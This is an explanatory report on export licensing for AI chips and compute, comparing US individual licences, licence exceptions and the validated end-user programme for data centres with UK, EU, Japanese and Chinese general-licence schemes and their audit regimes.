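# General licences, pre-approved recipients and registration for frontier AI chips and cloud compute

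## What is an export licence, and how are AI chips controlled?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most trade does not need one. Governments require licences mainly for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Dual-use goods include certain machine tools, chemicals and encryption products and, since October 2022, the most powerful processors for training and running AI models. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

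An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the deal. If BIS agrees, it grants an individual licence, which allows the exporter to send stated items to a stated recipient. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also contain general licences, which anyone who meets published conditions may use without applying for each shipment. US rules call most of these licence exceptions, and the definition of "license" in BIS's *Definitions of Terms* excludes them. Whether general licences could cover the trade in AI chips depends on what an individual licence does and when the law requires one.

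### Four triggers

Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what they will use it for. *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements*, a Bureau of Industry and Security brochure for new exporters, lists these four factors and notes that a change in any of them may change whether a licence is needed.

All of them can apply to AI chips. The item matters because BIS lists the most powerful chips by their performance. The destination matters because a chip that an ordinary German buyer can receive without a licence needs one for China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extended that requirement from 19 November 2026 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees too high a risk of diversion (the passing of an item to a user, place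 or purpose that nobody authorised). The end user matters because the German buyer may be the local office of a Chinese company. The end use can also trigger a requirement on its own, for example if a data centre will rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. End-use triggers are much older than AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's general guidance, exporters must apply for a licence if they know that an otherwise exempt shipment will go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them, in certain named countries.

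An exporter can look up the item and the destination in a published list. Most problems in controlling AI chips start with the end user and the end use, which are harder to check because the exporter has to rely on what the customer discloses and on its own enquiries.

An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one. BIS publishes a review policy for each class of case, and the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the current policies for advanced chips. Most applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo face a presumption of denial, but BIS reviews applications for some less powerful chips for China case by case. Applications for the United Arab Emirates, and for a number of countries that BIS classes as a lower concern than the embargoed ones, start from a presumption of approval.

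### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines exports to include both shipments out of the United States and releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Under the bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer within a single foreign country as "a change in end use or end user of an item".

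If an American distributor ships a server to a company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an export. If the company then sells the server to a buyer in Bangkok, that is a reexport. If it instead sells the server to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is a transfer. Keeping the server but putting it to a different use may also be a transfer. Each of these steps can require a licence, and the duty to apply can fall on a foreign company that has never dealt with BIS.

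Whether a shipment is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer can decide whether a sale is possible. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved to case-by-case review for some commercially available chips going to China and Macau. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this policy covers only exports from the United States. Reexports and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Asia has to enter the United States before anyone can send it to China under case-by-case review.

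### How US law reaches a chip abroad

US-made goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. Foreign-made goods can also be subject to the EAR in two main cases. The first is when a product contains more than a small permitted share of controlled American content (the "de minimis" share). The second is when it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. A "foreign direct product rule" can then bring it under the EAR even if it contains no American parts.

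The foreign direct product rule is the main basis for controlling AI chips, because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, has them made largely in Taiwan. BIS applies its rule for advanced chips worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to them after somebody builds it into a foreign-made board or server. If a Malaysian firm assembles a server with a Taiwanese-made processor, for example, the EAR still apply to the processor when the server changes hands. A seller who knows that the chips will serve a prohibited data-centre use cannot avoid the controls by arguing that the chips are only a small part of a foreign product.

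This legal reach gives BIS grounds to act against an unlawful resale once the agency learns of one, but it does not reveal where any chip is.

### What counts as knowledge

Some licence requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a fact, for example that a shipment will end up in a particular kind of data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge of a fact to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and treats "reason to know" as a variant of the term. BIS may infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts it already has or wilfully avoids learning facts it could have had.

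BIS has used the full breadth of the definition. In July 2025, BIS and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes the BIS part of the settlement as based on what the company had reason to know, including what it knew to be highly probable, and presents this as an escalation. For AI chips, under the November 2026 rule, an exporter has a "red flag" (a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead) if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its own customers.

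The standard still has a gap. A competent fraudster may obtain chips from a careful exporter without the exporter having knowledge in the legal sense. Requirements based only on the item and its destination avoid this gap because they apply whatever the exporter believed.

### The entries for chips and servers

BIS lists the items it controls in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. Computers and assemblies that contain such chips fall under 4A090, where the 4 stands for computers.

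Most of 3A090's present structure dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier criteria with two simpler paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers a band below them. Paragraph .c, added later, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The 2023 rule also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries. These identify items that reach the AI-chip performance levels but are classified under another entry, such as a server classified by its encryption functions.

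The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. The Compute Law Blog gives the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the formula has a 2 because this counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips generally process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable.

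Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor announced in 2022, illustrates the calculation. Nvidia's specification for the server version (SXM) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in the data and doubles the nominal speed. TPP uses the speed without sparsity, which is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. The H100's TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast but the bit length is halved.

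Under the 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip falls in paragraph .a if its TPP is at least 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls there if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. This stops designers from avoiding the control with small, dense chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. The January 2026 policy on China sets a ceiling of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second on the traffic between chip and memory, and the H100 is under both. The second limit is presumably there because TPP is a theoretical peak, which a processor can't reach if it has to wait for data.

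TPP also adds up across chips, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power uses a threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s; dividing by 15,800 TPP per chip gives nearly 760.

Chips can be difficult to classify before they are finished because a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a processor is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this problem. Under a note to 3A090.a, the foundry must now presume that certain logic chips from advanced production lines are controlled data-centre chips, unless it has an accepted reason to think otherwise, such as BIS's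 approval of the designer. The November 2026 rule removed some of the other accepted reasons for designers with links to China or to the five newly restricted countries.

Recent US rules use another name for AI chips. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term has the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in the November rule is therefore an AI chip, and the phrase does not imply superhuman intelligence. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, as the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era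 of Super Intelligence’* shows, so both terms will remain in use for some time.

### Headquarters and delivery addresses

A restricted-country company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS lists the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition covers a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Californian company's subsidiary in Shanghai, although a chip for the Shanghai office still needs a licence because of its destination.

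In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to companies from restricted countries anywhere outside the United States, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by ordering chips through an office in Singapore and running them there. Demand still shifted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened, and links the rise to data centres that served Chinese customers over the network.

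In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the headquarters rule, for the most powerful chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that required licences worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and some exporters wondered whether the headquarters rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. The November 2026 rule then formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the headquarters test.

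Exporters therefore have to trace a buyer's ownership before they ship, as the National Law Review (2026) advised after the May guidance, because a shipping label does not show the buyer's ultimate parent. A company run from Beijing can also set up a new parent in Singapore, and finding out where it is really headquartered then takes some investigation.

### Why not review every shipment?

BIS could in principle make all these inquiries itself, one application at a time. As of August 2026, applications for the most powerful chips had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract and the aggregate TPP of the goods. BIS said it would generally limit the licence to the quantity on that order. A data centre that buys its chips in stages could therefore need a licence for every stage, with officials checking much the same facts each time. This is slow for the buyer and takes staff time that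 BIS could spend on buyers it does not know.

In October 2024 BIS introduced a scheme that vetted data centre companies once. American suppliers could then ship to an approved company under a general authorisation instead of seeking individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In return, the data centre had to meet strict security requirements up front, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026, but the problem behind it remains. When BIS waives the review of a shipment, no official checks at that point who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. Somebody must therefore establish these facts beforehand and have a way to notice when they change.

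## How do general licences and registration work for ordinary controlled goods?

Under a general licence, the exporter decides whether each sale qualifies, and officials later check its records. Britain publishes both detailed guidance on this arrangement and the results of its checks, so it makes a good first case.

### Using a British general licence

The Export Control Joint Unit, staffed by the British trade, foreign and defence ministries, runs the UK's licensing system. It calls its general licences "open general export licences". The UK Government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) took effect on 25 June 2026 and covers most of the dual-use control list. It allows exports to the EU's member states, 13 other countries (including the United States, Japan and Singapore) and some British territories.

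According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*, the government chose the newest destinations by reviewing its past decisions on individual licences. It added countries to which it had consistently approved these exports and where it saw little risk.

An exporter starts by classifying its product under the exact sub-entry of the control list, which the Export Control Joint Unit asks for. For example, a carbon dioxide laser with a continuous output above 15 kilowatts is 6A005d3a, and giving only 6A005 isn't enough. The exporter also has to know the end user's country and whether the goods will pass through a consignee (the party that receives a shipment, such as a distributor) in another country.

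The exporter then checks the exclusions. The June 2026 licence does not cover physical goods bound for a customs free zone. It also excludes goods that the exporter knows will be sent on unprocessed to a country outside the list, unless another licence covers the whole journey. An exporter cannot use the licence after learning that the goods may serve a prohibited weapons or military purpose. If it only has grounds for suspicion, it must make all reasonable enquiries and satisfy itself that the suspicion is wrong.

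The exporter then registers through an online system called SPIRE, giving little more than its name and the address where inspectors can see its records. It can generally start shipping at once, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*. The licence does not require it to name its customers at this point. An exporter that moves its records to a new address must register again, and the UK Government's *Using SPIRE to get an export licence* describes failure to do so as a breach. Three open general licences, for goods leaving after exhibitions and for historic military vehicles and artillery, do not require registration.

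In 2025 exporters registered 1,192 times for open general export licences and applied 14,849 times for individual licences, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). One registration can cover any number of shipments, so these figures don't show how much trade moves under each type of licence. Registrations seem to be rising. The UK Government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports 523 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a quarterly average of 362 since 2008.

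Only some general licences require the customer to sign anything. The June 2026 dual-use licence requires no signature, but the licence for military goods, software and technology requires an undertaking from each consignee, as the UK Government's *NTE 2022/29* (2022) reminded exporters. In the Export Control Joint Unit's *Military goods, software and technology undertaking template*, the consignee states how it will use the goods and promises not to pass them on outside the licence's terms. The exporter keeps the form on file and produces it at an audit.

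An individual licence also involves an undertaking, but the exporter must submit it with the application, according to the UK Government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*. Officials can therefore read it before anything ships, whereas under the general licence they may read it a year later or never.

After each export the company must keep its records for at least four years from the end of the calendar year. For some licences it must also file an annual return giving the year, the number of shipments, and the UK Government's categories for the destination and type of end user. The UK Government's *NTE 2026/02* (2026) updated the list of licences that require a return. The June 2026 licence also requires exporters to notify the government of the date, quantity and destination of permanent exports of certain sensitive items to Chile, Cyprus, Iceland, Singapore or Uruguay. These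 countries do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

The Export Control Joint Unit's *Compliance visits explained* (2018) noted that customs could check exports against a licence that specified value and quantity, but not against one that left them open. As late as May 2026, only a few open general licences required exporters to quote their licence reference on the customs declaration. The unit's *NTE 2026/13* (2026) announced that all relevant licences would include this requirement for physical goods. Officials will then be able to compare a dated customs entry for each shipment with the company's own log.

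### What an audit can find

The Export Control Joint Unit contacts new licence holders and schedules later inspections according to risk, based on the volume of exports, the goods and destinations, and the company's compliance record. The inspector and the company usually agree a date six to eight weeks ahead. The company fills in a questionnaire and lists everything it has exported under its licences, normally for at least the past 12 months.

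On the day, the inspector picks a sample of shipments from that list, without the company knowing in advance which ones, and asks for the paperwork. For each shipment, the inspector checks that the goods and the destination match the licence, and that any undertaking was valid on the date of export. The inspector also asks who in the company decides whether a sale needs a licence, and what happens when that person is on leave.

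Inspectors check documents, usually at the exporter's premises. They work from a list that the exporter drew up and do not visit the customer to see the goods. They are not technical officers, so they cannot give an opinion on whether a product has the right control-list entry, and a company that has misclassified its product in good faith could pass the inspection.

The unit made 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024 and 244 in 2023. The UK Government gives outcomes for 362 of them:

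| Outcome in 2025 | First check | Routine check | Revisit after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 26 (33%) | 82 (37%) | 38 (63%) |
| Generally compliant (minor errors) | 17 (22%) | 60 (27%) | 9 (15%) |
| Not fully compliant (repeated minor errors or one substantive error) | 16 (21%) | 42 (19%) | 8 (13%) |
| Non-compliant (significant errors) | 19 (24%) | 40 (18%) | 5 (8%) |

Adding the columns gives 64 non-compliant results, or about 18%. The reasons included exporting goods the licence did not permit, exporting to destinations it did not permit, missing undertakings, missing Ministry of Defence approvals and having no valid licence. The unit sent 66 warning letters and suspended two exporters' licences for repeated breaches.

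Inspectors gave priority to targeted and intelligence-led audits rather than a random sample, so the error rate of nearly one in five does not mean that a fifth of British general-licence trade breaks the rules. They also checked holders of open individual licences, which cover many shipments by one exporter, and some holders of ordinary individual licences. The figures do not show how many of the errors put goods in the wrong hands, which matters most for AI chips. A missing signature and a shipment to a forbidden country can both count as non-compliance.

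The results of revisits are more encouraging. Only 8% of companies were non-compliant when inspectors returned after an earlier failure, compared with 24% at a first check. Some of the difference may be because companies prepared for an inspector they knew was coming back, but preparing the paperwork properly is a large part of what the licence requires.

A company that fails receives a warning letter, addressed to the director responsible, and normally a revisit within six to eight months. If it fails again on the same licence, the unit suspends its use of that licence for three months. If the company is still non-compliant after that, the unit revokes its use of the licence. Ministers can also suspend a licence at any time, for example during a criminal investigation. Breaches of export control law carry up to ten years in prison.

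A company that loses a general licence can still apply for individual licences, but it has to wait for them. On the unit's newer licensing system, the median individual application took 19 working days in 2025, and only 53% met the target of 20 working days. Regular exporters therefore have a good reason to keep accurate records, since losing a general licence could delay every order by about a month.

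### The EU and Japan: looking at the company

The European Union has eight general export authorisations for dual-use goods, each covering stated items and destinations. National authorities administer them under Regulation (EU) 2021/821. A member state may require a company to register before it first uses one. Otherwise the company generally has up to 30 days after its first export to notify the authorities, so they may not learn that it is using the authorisation until after goods have left. They can inspect the company's records afterwards.

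For trade that falls outside these authorisations, a member state can grant one exporter a global licence, which covers a type of goods for several end users or countries, generally for up to two years. Officials review the proposed goods and the destinations or customers when the exporter applies, but they do not review each sale. The regulation instead requires the exporter to have an internal compliance programme, unless the authorities consider one unnecessary. This is a set of procedures for classifying goods, screening customers, training staff and stopping doubtful orders. Each member state decides what global licence holders must report.

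Britain's open individual licence is similar and generally lasts five years. According to the UK Government's *Open individual export licence (OIEL)*, applicants do not normally have to give details of end users, but they must get an undertaking from each one before shipping and keep it for audit. The government issued 247 of these licences in 2025 and rejected 44 applications. It rejects an application when the exports may need the closer scrutiny of an individual licence.

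Japan goes further in giving companies with better controls more freedom. Companies can apply to its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry for bulk licences, which last up to three years. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive combinations of goods and destinations. A special general bulk licence covers a wider range, but the ministry expects the company to have a registered compliance programme and normally inspects it before granting the licence. A special bulk licence covers continuing trade with the same customer. After shipment, the ministry relies on the company's records, regular self-assessments and inspections.

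Officials know much more about an exporter before the first shipment under the EU's global licences and Japan's more generous bulk licences than they would from a British registration, but they may still know little about a particular sale. A sound compliance programme makes it more likely that staff will ask who the customer is, though a dishonest customer may still have a convincing answer.

### US licence exceptions and the consignee statement

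American exporters generally do not register to use a licence exception. They read the conditions, decide for themselves whether a shipment qualifies and keep records. Where the law requires an electronic export filing, they also enter the exception's three-letter code, as the BIS rules on licence exceptions specify, so the government learns at the time of export that the exception is being used. The filings cover only goods leaving the United States, so a reexport from Malaysia to Thailand requires no filing.

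BIS created the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception in 2011 for destinations with a relatively low risk of unauthorised use. The exception adds a duty for the customer, as the rule published on govinfo relied on notices and signed statements to guard against reexports elsewhere. STA covers a range of controlled goods going to close US partners, and some less sensitive goods going to a second group of countries. An exporter cannot use it to avoid a licence requirement that arises from the end user or the end use.

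*License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, in the eCFR, the online text of the regulation, requires the exporter to tell the consignee how the goods are classified and get a written statement from it before the first shipment. In the statement, the consignee confirms that it knows the goods are being shipped under STA and agrees not to send them to any destination, use or user that the EAR prohibit. It also agrees to give the US government its records of the goods on request. If it passes the goods on under STA, it must get the same kind of statement from the next recipient. For certain military and space items, the consignee must also agree to an end-use check by the US government.

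One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same goods between the same parties. The exporter keeps a log that links each shipment to its statement and sends the consignee a written notice for each shipment. Government consignees in the eligible countries do not have to sign a statement.

BIS does not review the statement before shipment. BIS's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) FAQs* describes the purposes of the requirement as education and recordkeeping, and prescribes no form. The statement also makes it hard for a consignee to claim later that it had never heard of the restrictions, and it gives investigators a trail from one owner to the next. But the trail continues only if each owner gets a statement from the next, and a buyer who means to smuggle the goods can sign the first statement without ever asking for a second.

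### China's rare-earth licences

China has recently introduced a much narrower general licence. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on seven medium and heavy rare earths, some of which are used in magnets for motors. By May, monthly exports of rare-earth magnets had fallen below 1,750 tons, according to Caixin Global's *China eases rare earth curbs with first export licenses* (2025). Foreign manufacturers wanted faster approvals, and the issue became part of that autumn's trade talks with the United States.

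The White House announced on 1 November that China would issue general licences for rare earths and four other materials "for the benefit of U.S. end users and their suppliers around the world" (Pillsbury, *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals, Related Items*). On 18 December the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that it had approved applications from some exporters (Xinhua, *China approves general export licenses for rare earth-related items*, 2025). Its spokesman said that some companies now met the basic requirements because they had gained experience complying with the controls. Business groups still wanted more guidance on how the policy would work (Ji and Wong, *China confirms issuing first general licences for rare earth exports*).

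China's first general licences for rare-earth exports went to three magnet makers. Each allows one supplier to make multiple shipments to one or more buyers over a set period. *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth licences*, a Mining.com article that draws on Reuters, reports that only large Chinese rare-earth companies were eligible at first and that the existing controls stayed in place. Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of general rare earth export licenses to magnet makers* points out that relief would be uneven because the licences are tied to specific buyers. A manufacturer whose supplier had no licence covering it would still have to wait for individual approvals.

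Despite its name, this licence is closer to an EU global licence or a Japanese special bulk licence than to a British general licence, which any exporter can use on published terms. The ministry knows both the seller and the buyer before the first shipment and avoids only the repeat reviews.

Magnet exports had already recovered to 5,473 tons in October 2025, before the ministry confirmed any general licence, so it is too early to credit the licences with restoring trade. A general licence also does not protect a buyer from a change of policy. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reported that China had suspended a separate and much broader set of controls until 10 November 2026. Yet in June 2026 the ministry announced that it would deny ten named US companies export permits for dual-use goods, including rare earths (Sadden, 2026).

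### Forty shipments to twelve customers

Suppose a British company makes a controlled industrial sensor and ships it 40 times a year to 12 long-standing customers. All the customers are in countries listed on the June 2026 licence, and no exclusion applies.

The number of individual licence applications depends on how well the company can predict its orders. An individual licence generally lasts two years, or until the exporter has shipped the stated quantity. If every customer can forecast its needs, the company can make 12 applications every two years, an average of six a year. If it has to apply for each order, it makes 40. At the 2025 rate on the newer licensing system, about 19 of those 40 would take more than 20 working days and three or four would take more than 60. That rate includes difficult cases, so a company with trusted customers in friendly countries would probably do better.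 Either way, officials have the customer's name, the quantity and a signed undertaking before they decide.

Under the general licence, the company registers once. It classifies the sensor, checks each order against the conditions, quotes the licence on each of the 40 customs declarations and files the records of the shipments. It can ship without waiting for an official to review the same customer each time.

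Now suppose that one customer is a front for somebody else and has taken four of the 40 shipments. An inspector arrives and samples eight (the guidance sets no number, so this is only an illustration). The chance that the sample misses all four is:

(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 0.39

The inspector therefore has about a 61% chance of pulling at least one of the four files. If only one shipment was diverted, the chance is 8 in 40, or 20%. Even with the right file, the inspector may see only an invoice, a customs entry and a plausible company name. Under individual licensing, officials might also have missed the front company, but they could have checked its name against intelligence that the exporter does not have.

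Under individual licences, the company has to apply before it can ship to a thirteenth customer. Under the general licence, it can ship the same day, and officials may not see the customer's name until an audit. A licence tied to named customers, like China's, still requires a check on the new customer, but no further checks on the other 12. Under STA, which is lighter, the exporter would collect a statement from the new customer and keep it on file. For the original 12 customers, it would hold 12 statements, send 40 notices and keep a 40-line log.

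### When a general licence is a reasonable risk

The general licence probably works well for both the sensor company and the government, but that depends partly on the product staying much as it was when officials wrote the licence. Officials approve a control-list entry in advance, and the exporter decides which products fall under it. They can manage occasional changes by amending licences, as the UK did in 2025 when it removed Rwanda from four military licences and excluded naval nuclear propulsion equipment from 13. A product whose capabilities grow quickly is harder to handle, because a licence that was sensible for last year's model may cover a much more sensitive one this year.

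Officials also need good reason to trust the recipients as a group, since they will not judge them one at a time. The UK refused 508 standard individual applications in 2025 and cited the risk of diversion in 437 of them. Officials cannot make such refusals under a general licence, so it is safe only where refusals would be rare. The UK tries to ensure this by choosing destinations with a good record, but a good record with some goods does not show that a destination is safe for others. The UK licence lists Singapore, with some items excluded, while BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips there because of the risk of diversion. Both policies can be reasonable, because a Singaporean distributor that has handled sensors honestly for ten years may still be tempted by the offers it gets for AI chips.

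The harm one mistake could do matters because most checks happen after delivery. Suppose a company starts breaking the conditions just after an inspection, and the next inspection is a year later. The company then gets a warning letter, followed by a revisit in six to eight months, so the first suspension would normally come 18 to 20 months after the first breach. Ministers can act faster if they learn of something serious, but suspending a licence does not bring back goods that have already been shipped. This delay is tolerable for a few sensors, but officials would want to check a shipment before it leaves if it could do serious damage on its own.

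Finally, inspectors need records that they can check against another source. For physical goods, they can compare the exporter's log with customs entries, and the law lets them inspect and copy the files. But the exporter's records usually end with delivery to the customer, so a later resale appears only if the customer reports it. Electronic exports are harder to check because no customs entry records the transfer. UK exporters may keep summaries of controlled technology transfers instead of the original messages, and STA waives both the shipment log and the notice for software and technology sent electronically. Inspectors therefore have little evidence beyond the company's own account.

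## How does a government approve a recipient in advance?

Under the American validated end-user programme, officials examine a recipient and publish its name, and any supplier can then ship it the agreed goods without an individual licence. Britain's general licences instead approve a class of trade and leave each exporter to judge its own customers. BIS created the American programme in June 2007, according to its later notice removing three companies from the list (BIS, 2025). Until October 2024, the programme covered only recipients in China and India.

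### Getting on the list

Either the recipient or a company that wants to supply it can apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what the application must contain. The applicant gives every name it trades under and the street address of each site (a post office box isn't enough). It describes its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or a military. It identifies the items it wants by their exact control-list entries, gives the technical specifications and intended use of each, and explains how it will keep the records the programme requires.

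Someone with authority to bind the company then signs a statement agreeing to the limits on use and to site inspections by American officials. This statement goes further than most that buyers sign under the STA licence exception.

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve a recipient. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments are also members, according to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the main section of the regulation, the committee considers whether the applicant has kept to appropriate uses in the past, has obeyed US export controls and could prevent misuse. It also considers the company's technology plans, its dealings with American and foreign firms, and the export controls of the country it operates in. The committee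 can require officials to visit the site before it approves the applicant.

If the committee agrees, BIS sends a letter listing the items the recipient may receive and the conditions. It then adds the recipient to a list in the EAR. The approval applies to named sites and items, so a company with two plants in China can't assume that approval of one covers the other, and approval in China does not count in India.

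A refusal has little legal effect. It creates no new licence requirement, and suppliers can still apply for individual licences to ship to the same company.

### Life as a validated end-user

Before its first shipment, a supplier must get a certification from the recipient about the end use and the recipient's compliance with the programme. The supplier also gives the recipient written notice of the items it is shipping under the authorisation and their control-list entries. The two companies agree in advance when these notices are due, and one notice can cover several shipments.

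A validated end-user in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while one in India may also use them for military purposes. In both countries, the end-user must use the goods at its own site or one it effectively controls, and it needs BIS's permission to pass them on. The programme excludes goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

BIS periodically reviews the records and can ask to inspect them on site. Companies that reexport goods to a validated end-user also file a report by 15 February each year, giving the quantity, value and destination of what they sent.

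The facts about a company can change after it is vetted, so the regulation treats everything in the application as a continuing statement. If a material fact changes, for example because a new shareholder takes control, the company must promptly tell BIS. Until an inspector visits, BIS depends on the company to report changes that may count against it.

### Opening the programme to data centres

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to many more countries, and a year later it opened the validated end-user programme to data centres there. The new authorisation was available wherever AI chips needed a licence, except in countries under a US arms embargo. The authorisation covered items on the Commerce Control List that a data centre required and that needed a licence for the destination, apart from certain military goods and items excluded from the whole programme.

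The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes the extra information BIS wanted. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and disclose any links with organisations on US restricted-party lists. It also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the systems, and how much computing power each use needed. Cloud providers also had to explain how they managed their tenants' identities and access.

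Twice a year, an approved operator would report its stock of controlled items, when they had arrived and who had received them. It would also describe how its computing power was being used, list its current customers and say what each used it for. A validated factory has no equivalent duty. The operator could move equipment between its own authorised sites within a country, but it could not sell that equipment to another operator's data centre.

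The committee would also consider whether the host government had given assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. A company seeking approval needed its government to raise this with the Commerce and State Departments. A well-run operator could therefore be refused because of its country's relations with the United States.

The committee could tailor the conditions to the risk. The rule's examples included keeping out anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List (foreign parties that BIS subjects to special licence requirements) and not supplying computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. BIS later applied a threshold of that kind to data centres worldwide in its November 2026 rule.

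### Universal and national approvals

The October terms lasted 105 days, until BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. The rule sorted countries into groups and limited how much computing power many of them could receive. It also revised the data centre authorisation and divided it into a "universal" and a "national" form.

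| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in the United States or a listed close ally | Companies headquartered or located in most countries, but not Macau or an embargoed country |
| Coverage | Data centres in several countries | Data centres in one country |
| Customers | No customer list with the application | A list of current and potential customers |
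| Host government | BIS could withdraw the approval in a country whose arrangement with Washington ended | Outside the close allies, approval required an arrangement between the two governments |
| Moving chips abroad | 60 days' notice to BIS | The applicant explained how it could verify that chips had stayed in the country |

The universal form suited large American cloud companies. After one review, they could build in many countries, within limits on the share of their computing power placed abroad. Everyone else would generally have needed a separate approval for each country.

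BIS asked only national applicants for a customer list, presumably because it trusted companies from allied countries to vet their own customers. It also suggested that national applicants could verify the chips' location by timing replies between the chips and nearby secure servers. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice about the two approvals, a national applicant had to own the computing capacity it operated. A landlord that only housed other companies' servers apparently would not have qualified.

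### What a data centre had to promise

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contained 19 numbered requirements for both kinds of approval, although a few applied only to universal ones.

The physical requirements were the simplest to inspect. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling day and night or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed ways to detect tampering with the chips and procedures to prevent their seizure. BIS may have meant the seizure procedures to guard against host governments as much as thieves.

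BIS required the operator to meet cybersecurity standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level the US government sets for cloud services handling its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year.

There were further rules for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Operators had to store them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to them. If somebody could extract the weights through an interface within six months at its normal output rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed connection. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the rate at which this rule begins to apply is:

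1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

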